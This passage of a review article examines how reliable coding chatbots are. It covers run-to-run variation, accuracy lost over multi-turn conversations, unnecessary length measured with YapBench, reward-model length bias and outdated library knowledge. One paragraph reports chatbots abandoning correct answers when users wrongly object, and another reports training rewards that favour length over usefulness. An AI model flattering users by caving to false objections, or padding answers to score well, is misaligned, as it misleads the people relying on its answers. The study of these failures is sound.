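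Lowering the temperature made the programs more alike but no more accurate. On CodeContests, they passed an average of 16% of the tests at a temperature of 1 and 15% at 0.

Newer models can also vary without making errors. In *Co-Located Tests, Better AI Code* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 produced 6 to 11 different versions of the code in each experiment at a temperature of zero. All were correct and differed only in details such as variable names, comments and layout. The variation would therefore have appeared in a comparison of the text but not of the test results.

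*Large Language Models for Fault Localization* (Xiao, Gong and colleagues, 2025) covers debugging, which is closer to what people ask chatbots. The researchers gave four models Java code with known bugs and asked which lines were faulty. They repeated each request 13 times at a temperature of zero, and counted a reply as correct only if it listed exactly the right lines. The results below are for 163 short programs with bugs inserted by people. Agreement is the share of pairs of replies that listed the same lines, for the median bug.

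| Model | Agreement between replies | Correct in one attempt | Correct at least once in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 100% | 46% | 51% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 100% | 46% | 55% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 72% | 38% | 50% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 72% | 53% | 69% |

Thirteen replies form 78 pairs, so an agreement of 72% could mean that 11 replies listed one set of lines and the other two both listed another. Gemini 2.5 Flash was the most accurate model but not the most consistent.

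On 395 real bugs from larger projects, agreement fell to between 36% and 54%. With the bug report added, agreement rose to between 54% and 72%, and accuracy also improved. Gemini 2.5 Flash's single-attempt success rate, for example, rose from 5% to 18%. Some of the variation therefore seems to come from missing information.

Individual answers can vary while the overall score barely changes. In *Validating Formal Specifications*, GPT-5 wrote test cases for 43 software requirements in three runs. Its success rate was close to 96% each time, but the number of valid test cases changed between runs for 10 of the requirements.

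Overall scores can also vary between runs, especially for coding agents, whose runs have many steps. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 agent runs on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repair tasks. An agent's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on the run, so an improvement of two or three points in a single run may be due to chance. They calculated that researchers need about 9 runs to detect a gain of two points and about 36 to detect a gain of one (summarised in *Identical Runs, Different Results*, 2026). Detecting a gain half as large takes four times as many runs because random error shrinks only with the square root of the number of runs.

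### What agreement between runs can show

A user can ask the same question in three new chats and go with the majority. Suppose that each reply has a 70% chance of being correct, independently of the others. The chance that all three are correct is

0.7³ = 34%,

and the chance that at least two are correct is

0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 78%.

The majority answer from repeated runs is somewhat more reliable than a single reply, but only if the chatbot is usually right. If each reply had a 40% chance of being correct, the majority of three independent replies would be right only 35% of the time.

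The calculation also assumes that the errors are independent, but all three replies come from the same model. A model with an old training cutoff, for example, may recommend `DataFrame.append` in every chat. In the extreme case, the chatbot answers the same 70% of questions correctly every time and gets the other 30% wrong every time. Its average accuracy is still 70%, but asking again no longer helps.

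| Result of three runs | Independent errors | Same result every time |
|---|---|---|
| All correct | 34% | 70% |
| Majority correct | 78% | 70% |
| All wrong | 3% | 30% |

Agreement between replies is also weaker evidence that they are right when they share errors. Suppose three replies to a yes-or-no question each have a 70% chance of being right, and all three agree. If their errors are independent, the chance that they are right is 34.3 / (34.3 + 2.7), or 93%. If their errors are fully shared, the chance is still 70%.

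The debugging results are much closer to the case where every attempt fails on the same bugs. If each of GPT-4.1 mini's attempts at each bug had an independent 46% chance of success, ten attempts would find the right lines at least once for 99.8% of the bugs. The actual figure was 51%. Xiao and colleagues used a temperature of zero, which makes repeated replies more alike. Replies in an ordinary chat might vary more, but a higher temperature can't give the model knowledge it lacks.

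Asking a different chatbot may help, though its errors are not fully independent of the first one's. The five models in Churilov's study came from four companies and still invented 104 of the same package names.

### Contradictions within an answer

ChatGPT's answers about the JavaScript check `if (elem)` and the C++ array, both described earlier, contradict themselves, so a careful reader could notice that something was wrong with each one without knowing the accepted answer.

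Kabir and colleagues' codebook has no label for this fault, so their study does not measure how common it is. Labellers could add one for pairs of sentences that cannot both be true and for explanations that do not match the code. Finding no contradictions is only weak evidence that an answer is correct, since an answer can be wrong in the same way throughout.

### When the user objects

A chatbot can also contradict itself because the user disagrees. Suppose it correctly explains that Python creates the default list once, and the user replies that Python creates a new list for each call. If the chatbot apologises and agrees, it has replaced a correct answer with a wrong one. The FlipFlop experiment, which *Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL* (2025) cites, found that models' performance dropped when someone challenged their answers.

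A test of this for programming would need both false objections to correct answers and valid objections to wrong ones. A chatbot that never changed its answer would do perfectly on the false objections but would be useless to a user who had found a real bug. When a chatbot does change its answer, one of the two versions is wrong, but the change doesn't show which. In the example, calling the function twice would show which one is wrong.

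### When new code breaks old code

Ma, Huang and colleagues studied contradictions between code written at different points in a conversation. In each eight-turn conversation, the model wrote a short Python function, and the user then asked for seven changes, such as input checks, support for more types of input, and faster code. The function still had to do everything it did before, so the researchers ran the original tests after every turn.

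All six models got worse in later turns. GPT-4o's test pass rate fell from 90.2% after the first turn to 72.4% after the eighth, and Llama 3.1's fell from 76.1% to 31.6%. In 40% to 73% of the tasks, depending on the model, the code lost some behaviour that had worked earlier. More than half of GPT-4o's drop came in the second turn, when the user asked for input checks.

Four of the researchers classified 384 failures by cause. The most common cause (28.6%) was a new check that rejected valid input. For example, a function that adds up a list should return 0 for an empty list, but a model asked to add checks might make it report an error instead. In another 26.6%, new logic contradicted the old logic. Only 21.1% came from forgetting an earlier requirement or part of the earlier code, so failing to make new code fit the old was a more common problem than forgetting.

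The functions were all small, and the models date from 2024 and 2025. Every conversation also followed the same script of seven changes, whether or not they suited the function.

### Losing accuracy over several turns

People often leave out details and add them later. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, measured how this affects 15 models. They split complete instructions for six kinds of task, including writing Python functions, into smaller pieces. A language model simulated the user and revealed at most one piece per turn.

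Suppose a user asks for a function that returns the second-largest number in a list. The chatbot immediately writes `sorted(numbers)[-2]`, which sorts the list and takes the second-to-last number. The user then adds that repeated numbers should count once. For the list 5, 5, 3, the answer should now be 3, but the code returns 5. If the chatbot adds to its first attempt instead of reconsidering it, it may never remove the mistake.

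Performance fell by an average of 39% across the six tasks. The researchers also gave the models all the pieces at once as a list, to check that splitting the instructions had not removed information. The table shows the average scores for the Python task.

| Model | Full instruction | All pieces in one message | One piece per turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 78.0% | 76.2% | 65.6% |
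| GPT-4.1 | 96.6% | 88.7% | 72.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.4% | 95.7% | 68.1% |
| o3 | 86.4% | 87.2% | 53.0% |
| Average of all 15 models | 72% | 66% | 51% |

Most of the loss comes from spreading the information over several turns, with rewording explaining a small part. The models did worse even though they could make several attempts and a conversation ended as soon as one answer was correct. In a smaller experiment with two models, splitting the instruction into just two pieces was enough to cause the problem.

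Laban and colleagues ran each conversation ten times. Compared with giving the full instruction at once, conversations lowered the 90th percentile score by only 16% on average, but more than doubled the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles, to about 50 points. The models could often still solve the task, but success depended far more on chance. Setting the temperature to zero cut GPT-4o's gap from 17.8 points to 2.8 when it received the full instruction, but left a gap of around 30 points in conversations, where a small difference in an early reply can change the later ones. *No Need to Lift a Finger Anymore?* (2023) found that an early ChatGPT's repairs over several rounds also varied in correctness, even at a temperature of zero.

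Laban and colleagues attribute the loss to models answering too early, filling gaps with assumptions and then relying on their own wrong attempts. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) puts more weight on a mismatch between what users mean and how models interpret them. Rewriting the users' messages to make their intent clearer recovered much of the lost performance. The two explanations are compatible, because a model that wrongly assumes an unstated detail has also misread what the user wants.

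When Laban's team repeated the test with newer models, the loss fell from 39% to 33%, according to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*. It fell most on Python tasks, where some models lost only 10% to 20%. Training can reduce the loss further, at least in small models. In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) trained models to respond to gradually revealed instructions as they would to complete ones, and the models reached 92% to 100% of their single-message performance.

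## Measuring unnecessary length

An answer can be correct and consistent from one run to the next, yet be far longer than the asker needs. A program can measure length by counting words, characters or tokens, but a simple count cannot detect verbosity, which is text that the reader does not need in order to understand or use the answer. This is because a long answer to a hard debugging question may need every sentence, while a short reply to a request for one command may be mostly padding.

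Suppose the beginner with the fruit basket function gets this reply, which is invented:

> You have a function called `add` that returns both fruits on the second call. Python creates the default list once, when it defines the function. Use `None` as the default and create a new list inside the function. Default arguments are a useful feature of Python that makes functions more flexible.

Under the codebook described earlier, the first sentence is redundant because it repeats the question. The last is excess because the beginner can understand the fix without it. Both sentences are true, but removing them shortens the reply from 51 words to 24.

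### ChatGPT's answers in 2023

Kabir and colleagues found unneeded text in 77% of the 517 ChatGPT answers they labelled, even though those answers were on average only about 25% longer than the accepted human answers (266 tokens compared with 214).

Human answers varied much more in length than ChatGPT's, with a standard deviation of 246 tokens compared with 88. The human figure is larger than the human average of 214 tokens. Since no answer can be shorter than zero, this suggests that many human answers were short and a few very long ones pulled up the average. The typical human answer was therefore probably well under 214 tokens, and the usual gap between human and ChatGPT answers wider than 25%.

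The 77% figure, like the 52% error rate, is a share of answers, so an answer with one unnecessary sentence counts the same as an answer full of them. The paper's introduction describes ChatGPT's answers as "more verbose than human answers", but the researchers labelled only ChatGPT's answers.

Of the answers with unneeded text, 46% had redundant sentences, 33% had excess ones and 22% had irrelevant ones. These percentages add up to 101%, so almost no answers could have had more than one kind, but Kabir and colleagues say that some had several. The figures may therefore be percentages of all the labels assigned rather than of the answers. Repetition was the most common kind either way. Irrelevant text appeared more often in answers with conceptual errors, as one would expect when a chatbot has misunderstood the question.

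| Group of questions | Answers with unneeded text |
|---|---|
| How-to | 87% |
| Conceptual | 84% |
| Debugging | 60% |
| Most viewed | 84% |
| Middle | 74% |
| Least viewed | 72% |
| Posted before ChatGPT's release | 83% |
| Posted after ChatGPT's release | 71% |

Kabir and colleagues attribute the high rates for conceptual and how-to questions to ChatGPT's tendency to elaborate definitions and describe every step. On the question about three JavaScript checks, for example, the accepted answer recommended one check and showed how to write it. ChatGPT described all three and added advice about object properties, but never said which check to use.

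In a smaller test, 12 programmers rated answers on a five-point scale without being told which came from ChatGPT. They gave the human answers 4.16 for conciseness and ChatGPT's 3.69, but rated the two almost equally for comprehensiveness (3.89 and 3.98).

### Four models of 2026

Hu and colleagues' study of hardware questions covers newer models and also includes rates for human answers. The researchers put each of 363 Stack Overflow questions to one of four models, chosen at random: Qwen3.5, DeepSeek-V4, GPT-5.4 or Gemini-3.1. The model received only the question's title and body.

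Nineteen hardware engineers with one to three years of experience then each judged the answers to about 19 questions. They saw the model's answer next to the accepted human one and checked each for two faults. An answer was redundant if the part that addressed the question contained repeated, overlapping or off-topic solutions. It was verbose if it contained unnecessary background, summaries or irrelevant additions.

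| Fault | Human answers | Model answers |
|---|---|---|
| Redundant | 4.4% | 65.7% |
| Verbose | 5.8% | 69.1% |

The two rates for the models add up to 134.8%, so at least a third of their answers had both faults. A language model separately counted the solutions in each answer and found an average of 4.0, ranging from 3.2 for Gemini-3.1 to 5.5 for GPT-5.4. Each model answered different questions, which may explain part of the difference.

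One question concerned code that would not compile. The model's answer explained two faults, a mismatched name and a mismatched signal width, and then printed the code with both corrected. The study's method for shortening answers removed the corrected code as a repetition. An engineer who wanted to paste working code into a file might have preferred to keep it.

The questionnaire shuffled the order of the two answers, but the engineers knew which one came from a model. Most questions also had only one rater. A second person relabelled a subset and agreed with 91.5% of the judgments (kappa 0.84), but if that person also knew the source of each answer, both raters could have had the same bias.

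Bias is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because it would have had to change the verdict on about 60% of the model answers. The automatic count also showed several solutions in a typical answer. The exact size of the gap is less certain, partly because the human answers are a favourable sample. Each had satisfied the person who asked, on a site meant for narrow questions.

Answers to requests for new code had the worst problems, while answers to conceptual questions had comparatively mild ones. In the 2023 study, though, answers to conceptual questions were among the worst. Only about 37 of the 363 questions asked for new code, so a percentage for that group has a margin of error of up to 16 points. The result for conceptual questions is more reliable, because all four models also wrote less surrounding text for them than for debugging questions.

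The fall from 77% in 2023 to 69.1% in 2026 does not show that chatbots became more concise. The two studies used questions from different fields, and the newer one classified answers that merely offered too many solutions as redundant rather than verbose.

### YapBench: counting the extra characters

Neither study measures how much unneeded text an answer contains. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (Borisov, Gröger et al., 2026) introduced YapBench, a benchmark that does. It uses only prompts that need just a short answer, and compares each reply with a minimal sufficient answer, the shortest one that is still correct, clear and complete enough to use.

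There are 304 prompts in three categories:

- 60 empty or unclear messages, such as "help" or "42", where a brief request for clarification is enough
- 126 factual questions with a short answer, such as who wrote a particular book
- 118 coding tasks that need a single line, such as a Git command or a database query

The YapScore of a reply is the number of extra characters. If L is the length of the reply and B is the length of the minimal sufficient answer, then

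YapScore = max(0, L − B).

One prompt asks how to count the lines in a file called `file.txt`. The minimal sufficient answer is

```
wc -l file.txt
```

which has 14 characters, including spaces. A reply with only this command scores 14 − 14 = 0. The paper's longer example also says what `wc` stands for, explains the `-l` option and describes the output. As printed, it has 142 characters and would score 142 − 14 = 128. The paper itself gives a length of 173 and a score of 159, so the published example may have lost some text or formatting.

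A model's YapIndex is the average of its median scores in the three categories, and a lower score is better. Using medians keeps a few extremely long replies from dominating. GPT-3.5 Turbo, for example, has medians of 18, 36 and 14, so its YapIndex is (18 + 36 + 14) / 3 = 22.7.

The table shows nine of the benchmark's 76 entries. Where the benchmark lists a model both with and without reasoning, the table uses the entry without reasoning.

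| Model | Unclear messages | Factual questions | One-line coding | YapIndex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 18 | 36 | 14 | 22.7 |
| GLM-4.7 | 138.5 | 58.5 | 2 | 66.3 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 55.5 | 153.5 | 1.5 | 70.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 190 | 49.5 | 21 | 86.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 217.5 | 50.5 | 23 | 97 |
| GPT-4o | 57.5 | 48.5 | 395.5 | 167.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 283.5 | 130 | 441.5 | 285 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 391 | 195.5 | 1,033 | 539.8 |
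| GLM-4.5 | 1,199.5 | 985.5 | 2,096 | 1,427 |

On the coding tasks, the medians range from 1.5 extra characters for Grok 4 Fast to 2,096 for GLM-4.5. Half of the entries exceed about 461 characters, or roughly 80 words added to a single line of code. Twelve entries are below 30.

Claude Sonnet 4.5, when asked for the Git command that shows the state of a project, gave `git status` but also explained what the command shows, printed sample output and listed several variations. Claude Opus 4.5, from the same company and generation, typically added only 23 characters on these tasks.

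Wordiness can also change quickly between versions. GLM-4.5 typically added more than 2,000 characters to a line of code, while GLM-4.7 added 2. Reasoning cut DeepSeek V3.2's median from 741 to 207.5, raised Qwen Plus's from 558.5 to 1,010.5, and left Claude Opus 4.5's at 23. The scores exclude any reasoning that the service reported separately from the final reply.

Newer models were slightly wordier. Across the 57 entries with a known release date, the correlation between release date and YapIndex was 0.21, so release date accounts for only about 4% of the variation (0.21² = 0.04). The results describe models available at the end of 2025, and companies have since replaced many of them.

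YapBench doesn't check whether a reply is correct, because its creators chose tasks they expected almost any model to get right. The invented command `git delete commit` would score about as well as a real command of the same length. Extra text can also contain errors. When asked for the smallest planet, Grok 4.1 Fast correctly answered Mercury but added that Pluto has a larger diameter, even though the same reply gave diameters of 4,879 km for Mercury and 2,377 km for Pluto.

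### Why GPT-3.5 has the best score

GPT-3.5 Turbo has the lowest YapIndex overall and ranks fifth on the coding tasks. In 2023, however, Kabir and colleagues judged most answers from the free version of ChatGPT, which ran on GPT-3.5, to be verbose. These results are compatible because the tests differed in several ways.

The prompts were different. Stack Overflow users describe their situation, include code and often ask more than one thing, so a chatbot has material to repeat and several points to expand on. YapBench's coding prompts ask for one line. Question type alone does not explain the difference, because most of these prompts are how-to questions, which got the most verbose answers in 2023.

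The two teams also accessed the model differently. Kabir and colleagues pasted the questions into the ChatGPT website, where OpenAI can add hidden instructions about style. Borisov and colleagues used the API without any such instructions and set the temperature to zero. The teams may also have used different versions of GPT-3.5.

The 2023 labels record whether an answer contains any unneeded sentence, while YapScore counts characters, so a reply with one short unneeded sentence would fail on the labels but do well on YapScore. A good YapScore rank means only that the other models added more unneeded text. Kabir and colleagues tested only GPT-3.5 in their main sample, so their results do not show whether it was wordier than other chatbots.

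A direct test would give GPT-3.5 and newer models the same full questions and the same access, and have people label the answers without knowing which model wrote them.

### Rewards for length

The main suspected cause of unnecessary length is the preference training described earlier, in which a second model, called a reward model, learns to predict which replies people prefer. Longer replies often contain more useful information, so the reward model can learn to give higher scores for length itself. Training then pushes the chatbot to write more, whether or not the extra text helps.

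In *Beyond Passing Tests*, a review of research on model-written code, Kadam (2026) cites a study that attributed most of the improvement in reward during training to longer responses. Kadam warns that this work did not examine code quality directly.

A training experiment by Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, supports the same explanation. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B with an ordinary reward R and, separately, with a version that shrinks as the answer gets longer:

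adjusted reward = R / (1 + α × ℓ / ℓ̄).

Here ℓ is the length of the answer, ℓ̄ is the average length of the model's answers to the same prompt, and α sets the strength of the adjustment. If α were 1, an answer of average length would keep half of its reward and one twice as long would keep a third, so the longer answer would need an original reward 1.5 times as high to end up with the same adjusted reward. The model's scores rose as much with the adjusted reward as with the ordinary one, but its answers were considerably shorter on average. Some of the length that the ordinary reward produced was therefore unnecessary for the improvement.

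However, not all reward models favour length. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five of them on school mathematics problems. Each problem had three answers: a correct one (171 words on average), an incorrect one of similar length (184), and a padded version of the correct one (477). A reward model without length bias should prefer the correct answer to the incorrect one just as often when the correct answer is padded.

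None of the five passed. An older model did no better than chance at preferring ordinary correct answers to incorrect ones, but usually preferred the correct answers when they were padded. Several newer models more often preferred a shorter, wrong answer to a padded, correct one. Their developers had selected training data to remove the preference for length, and Fein and colleagues conclude that such efforts can overcorrect.

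These experiments are good evidence that a reward can make answers longer, at least in the models tested. It is unclear how much rewards contribute to the length of answers from today's leading chatbots, because their developers do not usually publish their reward models. A reward model that penalises padding in mathematics may treat programming answers differently.

Penalising length can cause other problems. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a small Llama model with the reward

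R − λ × (number of tokens) / 100.

With λ = 4, an answer of 266 tokens would lose 10.6 points and one of 214 tokens would lose 8.6. The penalty shortened the answers, but the model also expressed too much confidence and became less accurate on open factual questions. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their original levels, so the penalty caused the change. Shorter programming answers could similarly lose a useful warning along with the padding, although the experiment did not test this.

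### Length bias in automatic judges

Developers and researchers also use language models as judges to compare answers. In a summary of earlier work, Borisov and colleagues report that GPT-4 tended to favour the longer of two answers of similar quality. In one experiment, the questions contained the answers and needed no calculation. The judges still tended to prefer long answers, even when the long one was wrong and the short one was right.

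A company that uses such a judge to choose training examples or decide which version of a model to release may unintentionally select for longer answers. The evidence for this effect is weaker, because the experiments show that judges can favour length but don't measure how much this has lengthened any particular chatbot's answers.

The preference for longer answers may also be partly reasonable. Another study in the same summary found that longer answers won mainly because they contained more information, which is an advantage when the reader needs it. To separate length from quality, researchers can compare answers of similar length or adjust the scores statistically.

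### Padding under uncertainty

A model may also write more when it is unsure. In *Verbosity ≠ Veracity*, Zhang, Das and Zhang (2024) tested 14 models on questions about documents and general knowledge. Every correct answer was at most three words long, and the prompt asked the models to be as concise as possible. The researchers counted any reply of more than three tokens as verbose.

On average, 74% of the replies from a small Mistral model and 14% of those from Llama 3 70B were unnecessarily long. The replies that also failed to answer fully were padded in five ways: vague wording, repeating the question, listing several answers, adding details and adding formatting. For example, when asked which costumes some teenagers had to wear, one model listed a pig, a donkey and a rabbit, but the answer was bunny costumes. A chatbot that suggests four possible fixes for one bug may be padding its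 reply in a similar way.

For the models whose probabilities they could read, Zhang and colleagues measured uncertainty by perplexity. If a reply has n tokens with probabilities p₁, p₂, …, pₙ, then

perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n).

Perplexity is 1 when a model is certain of every token, and 2 when it is, on average, as uncertain as if choosing between two equally likely tokens. For the other models, the researchers measured how much repeated replies differed. On all five sets of questions, verbose replies came with more uncertainty. They also contained less of the correct answer, by as much as 28 percentage points on questions about research papers.

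This correlation does not show that uncertainty causes padding, because hard questions could lead to both. A stronger test would keep the question the same, give the model the missing fact in some runs, and check whether its replies become shorter. The study also used very short answers and no programming questions.

The 2023 results for programming partly conflict with this. ChatGPT was probably less certain about the least viewed questions, since it made more errors on them than on the most viewed ones. Yet its answers to the least viewed questions were less often verbose. Kabir and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT had more information about popular topics and included more of it.

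Both explanations could be right for different kinds of padding. A model that knows a topic well may add background, while one that cannot identify the fault may list possible causes. Neither explanation fits the replies to YapBench's unclear messages well, because a message such as "42" has no correct answer for the model to know. Many models wrote several sentences instead of asking what the user meant. Borisov and colleagues interpret this as a habit of offering help.

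### Length in the code itself

Answers can also contain more code than necessary. One study that Kadam summarises found that coding agents' programs were 2.3 times as verbose as those in 473 public Python projects. Another found that model-written code tends to be shorter than the reference solutions but more complicated, so a short program may be harder to follow than a longer one. The studies used different tasks, so they do not establish that models write too much code in general.

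It is also unclear whether models that produce long reasoning write longer programs. Kadam found no study that measured this directly.

### When a longer answer is better

The minimal sufficient answer depends on the reader. For the fruit basket function, an experienced programmer may need only the corrected code. A beginner who copies it without learning why the list is shared can make the same mistake when using a dictionary as a default value. One of the 12 programmers in the study by Kabir and colleagues said of ChatGPT's answers, "It feels like it's trying to teach me something". The hardware engineers found the model's answer easier to read than the human one for 58.3% of the questions.

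YapBench does not measure this benefit, because it includes only prompts for which a short answer is enough. Its creators plan to add tasks that need detail, such as teaching and step-by-step instructions, so that the benchmark does not reward replies that are too short. Hu and colleagues note that more senior engineers might judge differently which text is essential and which is redundant. Beginners might also disagree with the engineers in the study.

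Warnings are another good use of space, but ChatGPT's additional text in 2023 did not usually include them. In a separate comparison of 2,000 pairs of answers, the human answers used more language about risk, and Kabir and colleagues observed that they included warnings about side effects more often. An answer can therefore be longer than the human one and still omit a warning that would prevent a mistake.

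Offering alternatives makes most sense when the question leaves out something that affects the answer. Suppose a user asks how to undo the last commit in Git but does not say whether to keep the changes. Two commands fit the request:

```
git reset --soft HEAD~1
git reset --hard HEAD~1
```

Both `git reset --soft HEAD~1` and `git reset --hard HEAD~1` undo the last commit, but the first keeps the changes and the second discards them. Each command is 23 characters long, so a character count cannot distinguish between them, even though the second could destroy a day's work. A good reply gives both commands with a sentence about the difference, or asks which result the user wants. Asking is shorter, but the user then has to wait for another reply.

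## Finding where a chatbot's knowledge runs out

No chatbot can tell from the Git question above whether the user wants to keep the changes. In other cases, the chatbot lacks knowledge about the software. A knowledge gap is something the model never learned, barely learned, or learned before the software changed. Four gaps are common in programming questions, and each needs its own test.

| Gap | Example | Test | Does web search help? |
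|---|---|---|---|
| Software that changed after the training cutoff | A function that a new release removed | Ask for code for a stated version and run it on that version | Partly, if the model follows what it finds |
| Rarely discussed tools and languages | A small Elixir library | Set the same task in a common and a rare language, and look up every name in the replies | It depends on the model |
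| Private project code | What a company's own function returns | Ask without the code, then with it | No |
| Facts the asker left out | The version, the error message or the goal | Remove one deciding fact from a complete question and see whether the chatbot asks for it | Rarely |

A model can give a wrong answer because of a gap in its knowledge, or because it got the logic wrong despite having learned the current function. Asking again with the missing page or file pasted in helps show which happened. If the answer is then right every time, the gap was probably the cause.

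### Older and newer questions

Kabir and colleagues divided their questions at 30 November 2022, the day of ChatGPT's release. ChatGPT gave incorrect answers to 47% of the 266 older questions and 58% of the 251 newer ones. If date made no difference, both groups would share one error rate, and the best estimate of it would be

p = (0.47 × 266 + 0.58 × 251) / 517 = 0.52.

The test divides the observed difference by the typical size of a chance difference:

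z = (0.58 − 0.47) / √(p(1 − p)(1/266 + 1/251)) = 0.11 / 0.044 = 2.5.

Chance alone would produce a difference this large, in either direction, about 1% of the time. The size of the effect is much less certain, since the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2 to 20 percentage points. The same calculation for the most viewed questions (45% incorrect) and the least viewed (58% incorrect) gives a z of 2.4.

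Kabir and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT answers more accurately when its training data contain more about the topic. That is plausible, but their split between "old" and "new" questions is a poor test of the training cutoff's effect. The dividing date falls 14 months after September 2021, the cutoff of an early ChatGPT model, so some "old" questions came after the cutoff. Many "new" questions probably concern features that had existed for years. Both problems would make the measured difference in accuracy smaller than the effect of the cutoff.

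ChatGPT may have done better on older questions partly because Stack Overflow is public, so those questions and their accepted answers may have been in its training data. It could then have reproduced a solution instead of working one out. This could also explain its better results on popular questions, which other websites often copy and discuss.

Newer questions may also be harder. Stack Overflow's users close questions that repeat earlier ones, and after ChatGPT's release people could ask the chatbot their easy questions instead. Popularity is less likely to explain the date effect, because the researchers sampled every popularity group from both periods.

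A different sample could separate these explanations:

| Question posted | Feature released | Could the model have learned the feature? | Could it have seen the answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the cutoff | Before the cutoff | Yes | Yes |
| After the cutoff | Before the cutoff | Yes | No |
| After the cutoff | After the cutoff | No | No |

If accuracy fell from the first row to the second, the cause would be either that the chatbot had memorized answers to questions in the first row or that those in the second were harder. A further fall in the last row would suggest that the chatbot lacks knowledge of the software.

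### Invented packages and recent topics

Churilov also compared older and newer topics, using prompts labeled "AT" and "LY". Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024) collected these prompts for *We Have a Package for You!* and called the two sets "all-time" and "recent". AT therefore means all-time, and LY evidently means last year, which was 2023 when they collected the prompts.

For the Stack Overflow prompts, Spracklen and colleagues chose 240 topics and took the 20 most upvoted questions on each. They did this once for all years before 2023 and once for 2023 alone. For the other prompts, they used a language model to turn package descriptions into coding tasks. One set covers packages popular before 2023, and the other packages that became popular during that year.

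The table shows the percentage of package mentions that were invented, and the rise from AT to LY in percentage points.

| Model | Stack Overflow, AT | Stack Overflow, LY | Rise | Model-written, AT | Model-written, LY | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.03% | 3.46% | 1.43 | 3.79% | 4.19% | 0.40 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.00% | 2.56% | 0.56 | 4.56% | 5.13% | 0.57 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.67% | 3.04% | 0.37 | 5.37% | 6.15% | 0.78 |
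| DeepSeek V3.2 | 2.68% | 4.15% | 1.47 | 4.97% | 5.70% | 0.73 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 1.52% | 1.82% | 0.30 | 5.37% | 6.28% | 0.91 |
| All models | 2.28% | 3.10% | 0.82 | 4.79% | 5.44% | 0.65 |

All five models invented more packages on the recent topics, for both kinds of prompt. Across the models, the rate was 36% higher for recent Stack Overflow questions and 14% higher for recent model-written prompts.

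The training cutoff is an unlikely explanation. Fan and colleagues report a cutoff of February 2025 for Claude Haiku 4.5, more than a year after the latest of these questions. Thin coverage is more likely, because people have had less time to write tutorials and discussions about a topic from 2023 than about one from 2012. The comparison also mixes date with popularity, since the AT questions are the most upvoted from many years and the LY questions are the most upvoted from 2023 alone.

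Spracklen and colleagues found the same pattern in 2024. All 16 models they tested on Python invented packages more often on recent topics, at a rate about 10% higher on average. They state the opposite in one sentence, but in their summary and the rest of that passage they report that recent topics were worse. Some of the models had cutoffs before the end of 2023, so missing knowledge may have mattered more than it did for Churilov's models.

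### Functions that changed between versions

A model is already out of date when its developer releases it. In the list by Fan and colleagues, the time between cutoff and release ranges from just over three months for GPT-5.2 to 14 months for GPT-5 mini.

Older changes cause errors too. When developers deprecate a function, they advise people to stop using it and often plan to remove it, but code that calls it stays online. *Don't Use a Cannon to Kill a Fly* (2025) cites a finding that programmers eventually replace only 22% of deprecated uses. Training data can therefore mix old and current usage, and a model may keep recommending the old function, as *What Was Once Learned May Need to Be Unlearned* (2026) explains.

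Earlier models did this often. *Don't Use a Cannon to Kill a Fly* cites a rate of 37.4% for GPT-3.5's suggested function calls. *When LLMs Lag Behind* (Ashik, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a range of 25% to 38% across eight Python libraries.

#### Writing code for a stated version

Many programmers have to work with an older version of a library, so the newest function is not always the right one. In *GitChameleon 2.0*, Misra, Islah and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can write code for the version a user names. They wrote 328 problems about changes in 26 Python libraries and ran each solution on the stated version. The versions date from 2014 to 2023, so most of the models had probably seen them in training. The difficulty was choosing the right usage from several the model had seen.

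One problem asked for a violin plot, a type of chart, in version 0.13.0 of the seaborn library. The plot's bandwidth, which controls how smooth the shape is, had to be scaled by 1.5. GPT-4o-mini used a deprecated setting, `bw`, and failed the test. The second line below uses a current setting.

```python
sns.violinplot(x="x", y="y", data=data, bw=1.5)
sns.violinplot(x="x", y="y", data=data, bw_adjust=1.5)
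```

The strongest models solved about half of the problems.

| Model | Solved at first attempt | Solved after seeing a test error |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50.0% | 61.3% |
| GPT-4o | 49.1% | 64.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 48.8% | 65.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 48.5% | 63.4% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 44.2% | 68.0% |

OpenAI's o1 had the best first-attempt result, 51.2%. Developers have since replaced all of these models.

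A solution can also fail because of faulty logic, so these results do not show how often the models used the wrong version. For the second column, the researchers returned the error from a simple test and let the model try again. The improvement suggests that the models often had the knowledge for a working solution but did not use it at first. However, some error messages may have revealed the answer; the one for the violin plot, for example, names the correct settings.

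Success also depended on the type of change. On the first attempt, models solved 55% to 65% of problems where a function kept its name but behaved differently, but only 25% to 50% of those that needed a newly added feature.

#### Changes after the training cutoff

Ashik and colleagues collected 270 updates to popular Python libraries, all from versions released after December 2023, too late to be in the models' training data. Of these, 45 deprecated or removed a function, 128 modified one and 97 added one. They then asked 11 models to write a short program that used each update.

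Every prompt described the change, for example that `scipy.histogram` is no longer available and programmers should use `numpy.histogram` instead. With only the description, 74.6% of the programs included at least an attempt to follow the update. Of those, 42.6% ran, which is about 32% of all the programs. When the researchers added the full documentation, the share that ran rose to 66.4%.

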